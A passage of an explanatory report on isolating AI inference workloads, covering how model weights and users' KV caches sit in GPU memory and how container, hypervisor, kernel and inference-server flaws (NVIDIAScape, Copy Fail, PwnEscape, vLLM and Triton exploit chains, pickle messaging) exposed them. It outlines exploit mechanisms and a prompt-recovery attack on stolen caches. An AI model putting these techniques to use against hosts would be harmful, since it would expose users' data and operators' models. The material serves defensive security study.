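# Runtime isolation of AI workloads: how weak separation exposes model weights and user data

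## What is exposed while a model runs, and what is meant to protect it

A large language model consists of weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and a program that does arithmetic with them. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it mostly takes place on graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. Most users send text over the internet to a provider that hosts the model, often on a machine rented from another company. To save money, one machine works on many customers' requests at once. Runtime isolation refers to the arrangements that keep these parties out of each other's data while the model is running. They protect what users type in and get back, as well as the weights, since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

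*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of hosted language models and defines five boundaries between parties that have reason to distrust one another. Two of these boundaries lie within the machine running the model, one between tenants (customers whose requests or programs share hardware or a server program) and one between the customer and the provider.

### The path of a request

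Suppose a doctor asks a hosted model to summarise a patient's letter. The letter crosses the internet over an encrypted connection and is decrypted on the provider's side, because the server has to read the request. An inference server, such as the open-source vLLM, then takes in the request and runs the model on it. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes how it divides this work among several processes, which are running programs that each have their own memory.

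An API server process receives the request and splits the letter into tokens, which are numbered word fragments. Host memory (the machine's main memory, separate from the GPU's) then holds the letter both as text and as a list of numbers. An engine core process decides which requests run next and manages the cached data, and one worker process per GPU runs the model. A server with four GPUs therefore has six processes by default, and the letter passes through all of them in some readable form.

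*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how model weights move from host memory to GPU memory when the service starts and stay there, unchanged and in plaintext, for as long as it runs. They cross the bus between host and GPU unencrypted. Common software also stores them in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so someone with a raw copy of GPU memory can work out where one layer ends and the next begins, even without a record of what is stored where. The paper cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt a neural network without loss from bus traffic alone.

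A worker process can use the GPU only through the GPU driver, privileged software on the host that reserves GPU memory, copies the token numbers across and starts the GPU programs that do the arithmetic. The model then processes the whole letter, layer by layer. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, which the next layer takes as input. Other data soon overwrites the hidden state. Each layer also produces two more lists for each token, a key and a value, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. The server keeps these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

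The model generates the summary one token at a time. For each new token, the GPU reads the weights and the cache, scores every possible next token, and adds the chosen token's key and value to the cache, which grows to cover the summary as well as the letter. The chosen tokens return to host memory as numbers, and the server turns them into text. Encryption resumes only when the text is sent to the doctor's screen.

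NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* for protected inference lists what is readable along this path: weights, prompts, responses, KV cache, the intermediate arrays passed between layers, and request metadata. In large services, the network between machines is another point of exposure. According to the *Architecture* page for NVIDIA's Dynamo software, a front end tokenizes the prompt and a separate worker builds the KV cache, which must then reach the machine that generates the answer. According to vLLM's *Security* guide, this kind of traffic between machines is "insecure by default", and the operator has to put the machines on an isolated network.

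### How much memory this takes

A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least two. If the model is split evenly across four GPUs, each holds 35 GB, and an intruder who can read only one gets a quarter of the weights.

The KV cache grows with the length of the conversation. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the formula:

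bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × dimension of each head × bytes per number

The leading 2 accounts for each token having both a key and a value. A head is one of the parallel units through which a layer draws information from earlier tokens. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, which gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token. *KV-LTM* (2026) gives the same figure for the later Llama-3.3-70B. The cache for a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 3.3 GB, while the conversation itself, as English text, would take up perhaps 40 KB. At 128,000 tokens, the cache reaches 42 GB.

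On four H100s, the weights leave 180 GB free, enough for about 54 conversations of 10,000 tokens if working space is ignored. A single copy of the server's GPU memory would therefore contain both the weights and dozens of users' conversations. The ratio of weights to conversation data varies with the model's design. By Singh's count, the much smaller Llama-2-13B needs 0.82 MB per token because all 40 of its heads keep their own keys and values, while DeepSeek-V2 stores a compressed version and needs only 69,120 bytes.

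### Why encryption on disk and on the network stops short

Most organisations already encrypt stored files and network traffic. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, observes that data in use in memory often has no such protection. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, identifies the same gap in cloud services in *Confidential computing*. The gap exists because a processor that multiplies a weight by an input needs the actual values of both. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, states that the computation must have full access to inputs, outputs and weights. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, would remove that requirement, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

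A more modest idea is to keep GPU memory encrypted and decrypt the data as the processor reads it, but decryption would have to keep up with the speed of those reads. An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so two of them take about 21 milliseconds to read 140 GB of weights, which they do at every step of an answer. Jain and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive for GPU memory, although some server processors encrypt their own, slower memory in hardware.

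Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Shadow in the Cache* that services almost always process, move and store the KV cache in plaintext, which they attribute to the delay that encrypting gigabytes would cause. But their own alternative, KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret matrices and a new shuffle for each block, mostly added less than 1% to response times.

An attacker who steals the cache can recover the prompt from it, and Luo and colleagues did this in several ways. The simplest inverts the model's matrix multiplication, but it fails on recent models. In Llama-3-70B, a layer compresses 8,192 numbers per token into 1,024 for the key, so there is no unique inverse. Their more general method, the collision attack, doesn't need one. The attacker runs a copy of the same model, tries candidate tokens for the first position, and compares the resulting keys and values with the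 stolen ones. When one candidate matches far better than the rest, the attacker keeps it and moves to the next position. Trying the most likely tokens first makes the search fast. The method works on any single layer, which takes up only 4,096 bytes of cache per token, so recovering a 10,000-token conversation requires only about 41 MB of the 3.3 GB cache.

Hidden states can also reveal a user's prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in models of the usual design, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, and it gives a procedure for recovering the exact prompt from them token by token. The attacks in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) recovered prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from internal states, and the test inputs included medical dialogues.

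These reconstruction attacks matter when somebody obtains the cache or the hidden states without the text, for instance from a storage pool, a network link between servers or a region of GPU memory. The attacker also needs a copy of the model, which the operator has and which anyone can download if the model is open. The operator of an ordinary service has no need to reconstruct the doctor's letter, because it can read the letter as plain text in host memory.

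### The boundaries between programs

Data must be readable to the program that uses it, so protecting it at this stage means keeping every other program away from it. The basic mechanism is the page table. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, and on every access the processor uses the program's page table to find the corresponding physical memory. If no entry in the table leads to another program's data, the program has no address through which to reach it. The operating-system kernel, the privileged core of the system, maintains these tables, which separate one process from another.

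GPUs use the same arrangement. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that on NVIDIA GPUs, each process has its own set of page tables, which the GPU driver fills in and a unit on the chip applies at every memory access. The driver usually allocates memory in 2 MB pages, so the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model take up roughly 67,000 pages. The tables are stored in GPU memory, in the same chips as the data they protect.

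A container is a packaged program, or a few, with its own view of files, network and running processes, so from the inside it looks like a separate machine. Kubernetes is the standard system for placing containers on machines, and its *Multi-tenancy* guide explains that containers are processes on a shared kernel. A flaw in that kernel can expose every container on the machine. Containers that use GPUs normally share the host's GPU driver too.

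A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, uses processor hardware to keep them apart, so an attacker who takes over one kernel must still get past the hypervisor. For this reason, Kubernetes' developers consider containers the weaker boundary. NVIDIA takes a similar view in its *Workload Isolation* guidance, which allows several tenants on one physical machine but only one in each virtual machine that runs workloads.

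These mechanisms control what programs on the processor can reach, but a GPU can also read and write host memory directly, without going through the processor's page tables. This is how it fetches prompts and weights. The Linux kernel's *VFIO* documentation ranks such access as the greatest risk a device poses to a system's integrity. The IOMMU is hardware that limits this access, using page tables that set which parts of host memory each device may touch. Red Hat notes that when a hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, the IOMMU confines the GPU to that machine's memory.

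The IOMMU does not cover all traffic between devices. Devices behind the same bridge can sometimes exchange data without going through it, so Linux puts them in one group and assigns them together. GPUs in a server also often have fast direct links to each other. Red Hat stresses that giving each tenant its own GPU does not separate tenants on those links, so the operator has to partition the links too.

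### Who attacks, and what goes wrong

Some tenants rent part of the machine and run their own code on it. Page tables, containers and virtual machines are meant to contain them. Other tenants only send requests to the same inference server as the doctor. The same processes handle their requests and the doctor's, so page tables don't separate them, and only the server's own bookkeeping keeps them apart. In Kubernetes' usage, "tenant" can also mean a team inside one company, where a degree of trust is reasonable.

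An outsider who takes over a workload can read everything that workload is allowed to read. If the workload is the inference server, that includes the weights and all current conversations, with no further boundary to cross. An outsider who takes over an unrelated program on the same machine is in the same position as a hostile tenant, and what else they can reach depends on the boundaries between workloads.

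The operator is the hardest of the three to keep out, because it configures every boundary described so far. The AI company Cohere acknowledges in *Security Model*, which describes a hosted service it sells, that without special hardware the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory. A dishonest employee of the operator, or an attacker who takes over the administrator's account, has the same access. A doctor who uses a hosted model may face two operators, the model's provider and the cloud company whose machines it rents, and the provider also has to protect its weights from the cloud company. Zhou and colleagues found that customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware defences against a provider on their own, because the provider has to install them.

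What goes wrong takes four forms, and they call for different repairs.

- Leftover data: one program gives up a piece of memory, the next program receives it, and nobody has erased the contents in between. The page tables work correctly throughout, since the memory now belongs to the newcomer.
- A crossed boundary: an attacker reaches memory that the tables, the kernel or the hypervisor should have put out of reach. Lin and colleagues did this on a GPU and read a language model's weights from another process.
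- Inference through a shared resource (here in the everyday sense of drawing conclusions): the attacker reads nothing forbidden but measures a side effect, such as how quickly the server answers, and deduces from it what somebody else has sent.
- Tampering: the attacker changes data or code instead of reading it. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes a case in which many requests share one cached copy of the same opening text, so that a single altered bit affects every request that uses it.

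The table cross-references the boundaries with the adversaries. It includes two kinds of special hardware: GPU partitions, such as NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), and trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas that the host's software cannot read.

| Boundary | Another tenant | Outsider in a workload | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping inside the inference server | Should stop tenants who only send requests | No help if the server itself has fallen | No |
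| Page tables, on processor and GPU | Should stop tenants who run their own code | Should confine the intruder to one process | No, the operator's software fills them in |
| Container | In part: kernel and GPU driver are common to all | In part, for the same reason | No |
| Virtual machine | Yes | Should confine the intruder to one virtual machine | No, the operator runs the hypervisor |
| IOMMU | Should keep a tenant's GPU out of others' host memory | Same | No, the operator configures it |
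| GPU partition | Yes, within one GPU | Should confine the intruder to one partition | No |
| TEE | Yes | Only if the intruder is outside the protected area | Yes, with exceptions |

The last row has considerable exceptions. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the design cannot stop side channels, physical attacks or flawed inference code inside the protected area. The operator can also still switch the machine off.

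In practice, an operator combines several of these protections, and a gap between two of them can make both ineffective. Red Hat attributes most failures in shared GPU installations to poorly coordinated layers, such as a scheduler that ignores how the GPUs are connected, and fewer to hardware limits, but it gives no figures.

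## Containers and virtual machines around GPU programs

The large majority of enterprises now run their GPU-based AI workloads on Kubernetes, and therefore in containers, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands*. A new container has no access to a GPU. Privileged programs on the host have to grant it access, and since 2024 researchers have repeatedly found ways to exploit this process to break out of a container.

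### How a container gets its GPU

To start an ordinary container, a program called a container runtime reads a specification listing the files and devices the container can access and the program it will run. The usual runtime, runC, has the kernel set up this restricted environment and then starts the tenant's program inside it.

This procedure leaves out two things that a GPU program needs. The first is device files, through which programs send requests to the GPU driver in the host's kernel. One container's permission list, reproduced in *Container NVIDIA GPU*, has an entry for each of four GPUs and three more for control, memory management and related tools. The second is the driver's libraries, in the version that matches the host's driver. Whoever builds an image (the packaged files from which a container starts) can't know that version in advance, so the container uses the host's copies.

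NVIDIA's Container Toolkit handles both. By NVIDIA's own account, the classic sequence runs as follows:

1. The container engine, such as Docker, calls the NVIDIA Container Runtime, a thin wrapper around runC.
2. The wrapper adds a hook to the specification and passes it to runC. A hook is a program that the runtime executes at a fixed point while a container starts.
3. runC creates the container but holds back the tenant's program. It runs the hook first, on the host and with the host's privileges.
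4. The hook reads the container's configuration to find out which GPUs it should have, then calls a tool that places the device files and driver libraries inside.
5. The tenant's program starts and can use the GPU driver.

Since version 1.18.0, the toolkit has by default used a Container Device Interface (CDI) specification instead, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. This file lists the devices and libraries for the runtime to add. It can still specify hooks, for which NVIDIA supplies a program that changes file permissions, creates links and refreshes the container's index of libraries.

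In either mode, a program with root privileges (unlimited rights on the machine) works on a directory tree that came from the image. Whoever built the image chose every file, link and setting in it, and on a platform that accepts customers' images, that person may be an attacker.

### NVIDIAScape

*NVIDIAScape*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes the simplest of these escapes. Wiz researchers reported the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-23266, to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest and published it two months later.

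The flaw was in a hook named enable-cuda-compat, which helps containers built for a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, run on a host with an older driver. The hook ran at a stage where, under the container standard, hooks inherit the image's environment variables unless configured not to. These variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts. On Linux, one of them specifies an extra library for the system to load into the program before any other.

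An attacker could therefore put a malicious library in the image, along with a setting that pointed to it. The hook's working directory was the container's file system, so the system found the library there and loaded it into a root process on the host.

The attack required no memory corruption or precise timing, only the library and three lines of build instructions. It took effect before the tenant's program started, so removing that program's privileges gave no protection against it.

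With root on the host, the attacker could steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on the machine, including the letter if the machine was handling the doctor's request. Wiz points out that the host doesn't have to be reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside the image. A developer who runs a poisoned image from a public collection is exposed in the same way as a cloud platform.

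CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces the bulletin in which NVIDIA rates the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. Administrators who couldn't upgrade could disable the hook.

The flaw affected every earlier version of the toolkit, but versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in CDI mode. Judging by NVIDIA's release notes, this is probably because version 1.17.4 stopped mounting the compatibility libraries by default, and 1.17.5 brought the feature back through the dedicated hook that Wiz attacked.

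The CVE record from MITRE (2025) includes an assessment from 18 July 2025, only a day after Wiz published, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no exploitation.

### The same mistake in other versions

Wiz had already found a way to escape a container through the toolkit in 2024. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes CVE-2024-0132 as a flaw in versions up to 1.16.1 that could give a crafted image access to the host's file system. In this type of flaw, called time-of-check to time-of-use, a privileged program checks that a file path is harmless and uses it a moment later. In between, the attacker changes where the path leads, typically by swapping in a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location.

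NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, as iThome's *容器逃逸* reported in February 2025. A second catalogue entry, CVE-2025-23359, describes the same kind of race with the same consequences, and according to GCVE (2025), CISA noted that a working demonstration existed. According to AVID, the 2024 flaw did not affect installations that used CDI, whereas NVIDIAScape, in the oldest affected versions, affected only installations that did, so an operator could not have avoided both flaws by choosing one mode.

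Similar but less severe flaws appeared in between. Version 1.17.0 fixed a flaw that let links created at start-up point outside the container. The July 2025 bulletin included a second flaw, rated 8.5, in the hook that refreshes the library index. A crafted image could use a link to misdirect that hook.

The latest of these flaws is CVE-2026-24260, another race between check and use. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 as vulnerable and 1.19.1 as fixed. The flaw has a severity score of 8.5, lower than NVIDIAScape's, because the attacker has to win the race. Red Hat offers no workaround that meets its own standards, so updating is the only real remedy.

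NVIDIA disclosed the flaw on 1 July 2026, and Amazon's Linux distribution shipped the fix on 20 July, according to AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026). OffSeq, which tracks vulnerabilities, had found no report of exploitation by 13 November. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaw, because a break-out inside a provider's data centre leaves few traces visible to outsiders.

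NVIDIA has reduced the damage its toolkit's hooks can do. Since version 1.17.7, for example, the hook that refreshes the library index has run in its own isolated view of the system. Until version 1.18.2, the toolkit also had a bug that gave a container access to every GPU on the machine when its configuration specified none.

Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three similar flaws in runC, the underlying container runtime. Two of them let an attacker access parts of the host by replacing a file with a link while runC is mounting it.

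### The kernel that every container shares

Even with a flawless toolkit, all containers on a machine would send their system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, to the same Linux kernel. In 2026 researchers found an unusual number of ways to gain root privileges through such calls.

Four of these vulnerabilities (Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and DirtyDecrypt) share a cause. The kernel keeps recently read files in memory, in the page cache, so that many programs can use one copy. Before it writes to a shared page, it should make a private copy for the writer. In all four cases, parts of the kernel that handle encryption skipped this step. An ordinary user could then alter the shared copy of a file they were only allowed to read, such as the password file or a program that runs as root.

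The Hacker News' *DirtyDecrypt PoC Released for Linux Kernel CVE-2026-31635 LPE Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Copy Fail was disclosed on 29 April and Dirty Frag a week later. It adds that a vulnerable machine in a Kubernetes cluster could let an attacker escape the pod, Kubernetes' unit of one or more containers. Red Hat (2026) tested Copy Fail from inside a container on OpenShift, its Kubernetes product, and concluded that the flaw was exploitable and that default controls probably didn't stop it. Attackers were using Copy Fail within days.

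Small differences in configuration can determine whether a kernel flaw is exploitable. Hyunwoo Kim, who found Dirty Frag, explains in The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026) that it combines two flaws. One works only if the user is allowed to create a namespace (a private view of the system), which Ubuntu blocks. The other needs a kernel module that most distributions leave out but Ubuntu loads by default. Together they gave root access on most distributions, and they rarely failed because they don't rely on timing.

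A misplaced exclamation mark in the kernel's packet-filtering code reversed a condition, which let an unprivileged user become root and escape a container, according to Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota*. The developers fixed the line on 5 February 2026. Operators had four months to install the fix before the security firm Exodus Intelligence published a working exploit on 8 June.

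AI systems now find some of these flaws. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, used its AI system to discover CVE-2026-72018 and to do most of the auditing and validation, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. The vulnerable code originally served IBM mainframes, and few people had examined it. A reorganisation of the kernel then made it reachable on ordinary x86 machines through a software device that imitates the mainframe hardware.

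NVD's *CVE-2026-72018 Detail* (2026) describes the fault as a missing bounds check. Real hardware prevents writes past the end of a registered block of memory, but the software version copied data without checking its position and size against the block's length. XBOW used a 16-byte out-of-bounds write to gain root privileges.

To exploit this flaw, an attacker needs CAP_NET_ADMIN, the right to configure the machine's network. Linux divides the powers of root into several dozen such rights, called capabilities, and Docker withholds this one by default. An inference server doesn't need it. Cybernews describes the required right as system-wide, which implies that holding it only over a container's own private network would not be enough. The danger comes from privileged containers, such as those that manage networking for a whole cluster. OSV's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026) rates the flaw 7.8 and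 the privileges required as low, which understates the need for CAP_NET_ADMIN. The fix dates from July 2026.

The growing ease of writing exploits is a better reason for concern than the number of kernel vulnerabilities. Cybernews reported that the security company Depthfirst had counted 5,976 published so far in 2026, but the kernel's developers assign a catalogue number to almost any bug fix that might conceivably affect security, and only a small share of those bugs allow a container escape. *Do Containers Still Contain?* argues that writing an escape used to take a skilled specialist considerable time, and that language models have removed much of that obstacle. One of the summer's kernel flaws supports this argument. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, an intern at the Singapore firm STAR Labs found it with AI assistance,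 in his first work on the kernel.

### Boundaries that don't rest on the host's kernel

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program. It receives the container's system calls, carries out most of them itself, and asks the host for only a small set of basic services. A program inside gVisor can't reach the encryption code behind Copy Fail, for example, because gVisor does not pass those calls on.

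gVisor cannot imitate a GPU driver. When a GPU program makes a request to the driver, gVisor checks the request against a list of known types and forwards it to the real driver on the host. All tenants therefore still share that driver and the GPU page tables it maintains. gVisor also adds work to every system call. Once the model is in GPU memory, the server makes few system calls relative to the amount of arithmetic, so the delay should fall mainly on start-up, when the server reads gigabytes of weights from files.

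Kata Containers go further by running each pod in a small virtual machine with its own real Linux kernel, while Kubernetes still treats it as a container. NVIDIA announced GPU support for Kata in March 2026 at the KubeCon conference in Amsterdam. Each pod needs memory for its kernel and time to boot it, but Help Net Security's report of the announcement gives no figure for this overhead.

In exchange, a tenant who exploits Dirty Frag becomes root only in a virtual machine that contains their own work. An attacker who exploits a fault in the GPU set-up code is confined in the same way if that code also runs inside the virtual machine. All tenants still share the hypervisor and the host's kernel, and only a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts, prevents the host from reading the tenant's memory.

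The channels between a virtual machine and its host also need to be secured. In September 2026, Docker fixed two flaws in Docker Sandboxes, its isolated environment for AI agents, in the parts that share files and connections with the host. According to Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026), a hostile guest (a system inside a virtual machine) could use symbolic links to get out of the shared folder and reach the host's files. The toolkit previously had the same kind of flaw.

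A virtual machine can use a GPU at full speed if the operator gives it the whole device, which is called passthrough. The host stops using the GPU, which sits behind the IOMMU, and the tenant installs a GPU driver inside the virtual machine. A flaw in that driver therefore exposes the tenant's own kernel first. Separate drivers also prevent a version conflict that Red Hat describes. When tenants share a kernel, one may need a new driver version while another depends on an older one, and an upgrade changes the driver for both.

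Tenants do not control the firmware or any undivided links between GPUs. Red Hat warns that a faulty firmware update can disrupt every tenant on the same hardware. The GPUBreach attack by Lin and colleagues also bypasses the IOMMU.

Idle hardware is a bigger drawback of passthrough than lost speed. Red Hat says passthrough has the most predictable performance of the sharing models it compares, but lower utilisation and a higher cost per tenant. It gives no figures for either drawback. For example, a tenant whose model and cache need 20 GB still occupies all 80 GB of an H100, leaving three-quarters of the memory unused. Because the GPU may access any part of the virtual machine's main memory at any moment, the host must also keep all of that memory in place and cannot lend the unused part to others.

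### Escapes from virtual machines

In 2026, Kim also published three escapes from KVM, the hypervisor that is built into Linux and that many clouds rely on. *ITScape* (Kim, 2026) shows how to break out of a virtual machine on Arm processors and take over the host's kernel. Kim describes it as the first public research of its kind for that platform. Januscape, which affects x86 processors, followed in July. That flaw had been in the code for 16 years, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026).

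The last of the three was Zapscape, a flaw in how KVM reclaims the page tables it keeps for a virtual machine. According to Kim's *Zapscape*, an attack on a cloud host requires two conditions. The attacker must control the guest's kernel, and the host must allow nested virtualization, which means running virtual machines inside a virtual machine. Cloud tenants normally have root on the machines they rent, which meets the first condition. Few inference tenants need nested virtualization, so an operator can turn it off to block both Januscape and Zapscape with little disruption to them.

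No such setting would have helped against PwnEscape, which Paulos Yibelo disclosed in October. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* traces the fault to the host's ordinary network code. To save work, a virtual machine may leave a packet's checksum for the host to compute. The virtual machine specifies where to write the result, and the host did not check that position properly. A misplaced checksum could change the packet's recorded header length from 20 bytes to 60 after the kernel had checked that length. The packet was only 28 bytes long, so the kernel copied 32 bytes of neighbouring host memory into its reply.

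By repeating this, Yibelo could read host memory, and in a laboratory set-up he then changed parts of the kernel's memory. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3. Linux developers merged a fix on 14 October, and Cybernews knew of no confirmed attacks. An engineer at Perplexity AI rediscovered the bug with an AI assistant in under two hours, starting from a one-word hint.

An IOMMU doesn't prevent this attack, because the virtual machine uses the host's network code whether or not it has its own GPU. Virtual machines can therefore also fail, and one failure can expose every tenant on the host, as with containers. But a virtual machine gives a tenant less code to attack, so there are fewer places for a mistake. A container can try any system call that its filters allow, while a guest reaches the host through the hypervisor, a few emulated devices and the code behind them.

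### Whether a container counts as a security boundary

Depthfirst says containers are no longer a security boundary. Wiz considers them a weak barrier and says a service with many tenants should have at least one stronger one, such as virtualization. The opposing view is that most escapes need an old kernel or a privilege that a well-configured container lacks, so careful operators run little risk.

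A container without CAP_NET_ADMIN is safe from CVE-2026-72018, but careful configuration only partly protects against Copy Fail. dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) describes a laboratory test of the exploit against rootless Podman, where the container's root user is an ordinary user on the host. The kernel blocked the final step to real root privileges, but the altered file stays in the page cache, where other programs on the host that use the same file will read it.

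Prompt patching also stops many attacks. According to iThome, CISA warned in June 2026 that attackers were using a kernel flaw from 2022. Only machines that had gone years without the fix were vulnerable. But patches sometimes come too late. After Linux's developers merged a fix for part of Dirty Frag on 5 May, another researcher worked out the flaw from the change and published an exploit before the distributions had updates ready. Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public* reports that the exploit for a different kernel flaw was public before any fix existed. Kernel developers are considering an emergency switch that would let administrators disable a vulnerable function until a patch arrives.

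NVIDIAScape is the strongest evidence against relying on containers alone. The attacker needed no privileges inside the container, and no patch existed when Wiz reported the flaw. A platform that runs its customers' images on shared machines therefore needs more than containers, however carefully it configures them.

A company that runs only its own inference server on a machine builds the container image itself, so an intruder has to break into the server before trying to escape the container. By then, the intruder can already reach the weights and conversations. A virtual machine around that server would protect only the neighbouring workloads.

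## Inference servers and hosting platforms with many tenants

An inference server such as vLLM, SGLang or NVIDIA's Triton handles many users' requests in the same few processes. Only the server's own code keeps those requests separate, so a single flaw in it can expose the model weights and every user's conversation.

Operators accept this risk because sharing makes inference far cheaper. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example is split across four H100s that together read 13.4 terabytes per second. To generate each token in a single 10,000-token conversation, the GPUs read 140 GB of weights and 3.3 GB of cache, which takes about 10.7 milliseconds. With 50 such conversations in one batch, they read the weights once for the whole batch, plus 164 GB of cache. This takes about 22.7 milliseconds and produces 50 tokens instead of one. Counting only memory reads, total output is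 therefore about 24 times as high.

The server keeps the conversations in a batch apart by dividing the KV cache into blocks and recording which blocks belong to which request. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke this separation in *Here is a GIFT*. They used a known flaw in an older version of vLLM to run their own code in the server, and replaced the function that looks up a request's blocks with one that always returned the first request's blocks. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, then each sent a greeting with their name, and both got a reply addressed to Alice. Page tables did not block the access because the GPU was running its normal programs on memory that the server process was allowed to read.

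A bug can expose one user's data to another without any attacker. In 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a fault in a caching system showed some users the titles and histories of other people's chats. Inference servers are also large programs that change quickly. Shi and colleagues counted 146,000 lines of code in vLLM, 244 imported libraries, 7,500 code changes in a year and 31 catalogued vulnerabilities.

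### Attacks through a request

Some models accept images and video as well as text, and the server has to decode these files before the model can use them. CVE-2026-22778, which the vLLM project disclosed in February 2026, let anyone who could send a video link to such a server run commands on it.

The attacker first had to get past address randomisation, a standard defence that places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses. They sent a broken image, which made the image library raise an error that included a memory address, and vLLM returned the error message to them. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, this address reduced the number of guesses needed from 4 billion to about 8.

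The next step in the attack was to send a video. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* traces the fault to a decoder for the JPEG 2000 image format, in a copy of the FFmpeg video library that vLLM used indirectly. The decoder stores brightness and colour data in separate areas of memory, and the colour area is smaller. The file can specify which data goes in which area, and the decoder did not check that the data would fit. Brightness data sent to the colour area therefore ran past the end and overwrote the memory beyond it. If that memory held the address of a function, the attacker could replace it with the address of one that executes system commands.

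GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reproduces vLLM's advisory, which rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. A default vLLM installation has no login, and requiring a key didn't help because one route into the server ran the vulnerable code before checking the key. The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, but only on servers with a video model, so text-only services were safe. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists no known exploitation as of 3 February, only one day after the disclosure.

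Wiz had found a similar chain in Triton the year before. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that the component that runs Python models consists of two processes that exchange data through a named region of shared memory. The name was supposed to be secret, but an oversized request triggered an error message that included the full name.

Triton also lets clients name a shared-memory region for their own inputs and outputs, which avoids sending large arrays over the network. Triton did not check whether the region belonged to the client, so an attacker could register the private region and then read and alter it with ordinary inference requests. Because the region holds pointers and control messages, Wiz saw several ways an attacker could then gain full control of the server, though it withheld the details. An attacker with that control could steal models, intercept users' data or change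 the models' answers.

Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed them in version 25.07 on 4 August. CISA noted no exploitation in its assessment two days later (GCVE, 2025).

Both attacks started with an error message that revealed details of the server's memory to a stranger. A generic message would have made either attack much harder and taken almost no effort. Decoding and fetching media safely is more difficult. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47617* (2026) describes a flaw from August in the part of NVIDIA's Dynamo that downloads images and videos. The attacker uses a domain name that resolves first to a harmless address and later to an internal one, so Dynamo requests data from inside the operator's network.

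### Messages between the server's own processes

A large model runs on several GPUs and often on several machines, so the server's processes send each other instructions and data. Many servers are written in Python and have used pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, for these messages. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call any function, including one that runs system commands. Anyone who can send a pickle to a process that loads it can therefore run code in that process.

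In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) reports that the security company Oligo found several inference servers that received pickles through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, over network connections that required no authentication. The developers had copied code from each other. In SGLang, for example, a comment at the top of the vulnerable file lists vLLM as the file's origin. Oligo recorded working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server.

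| Software | Repair, as of November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Switched from pickle to JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default, May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added an authentication code to messages, May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Switched from pickle to msgpack, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system | None |

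Switching to JSON or msgpack is a stronger repair than adding an authentication code, because these formats carry only data and a hostile message cannot call a function. An authentication code shows that the sender knows a secret key, but the receiver still loads a pickle. An intruder who takes over one machine in the group and finds the key there could use it to attack the others.

An attacker must also be able to reach the connection. This traffic should be on an isolated network, but Lumelsky found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some clearly belonging to production inference servers. The total is a poor estimate of how many servers were vulnerable, because plenty of other software uses ZeroMQ.

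### Uploaded models as a way in

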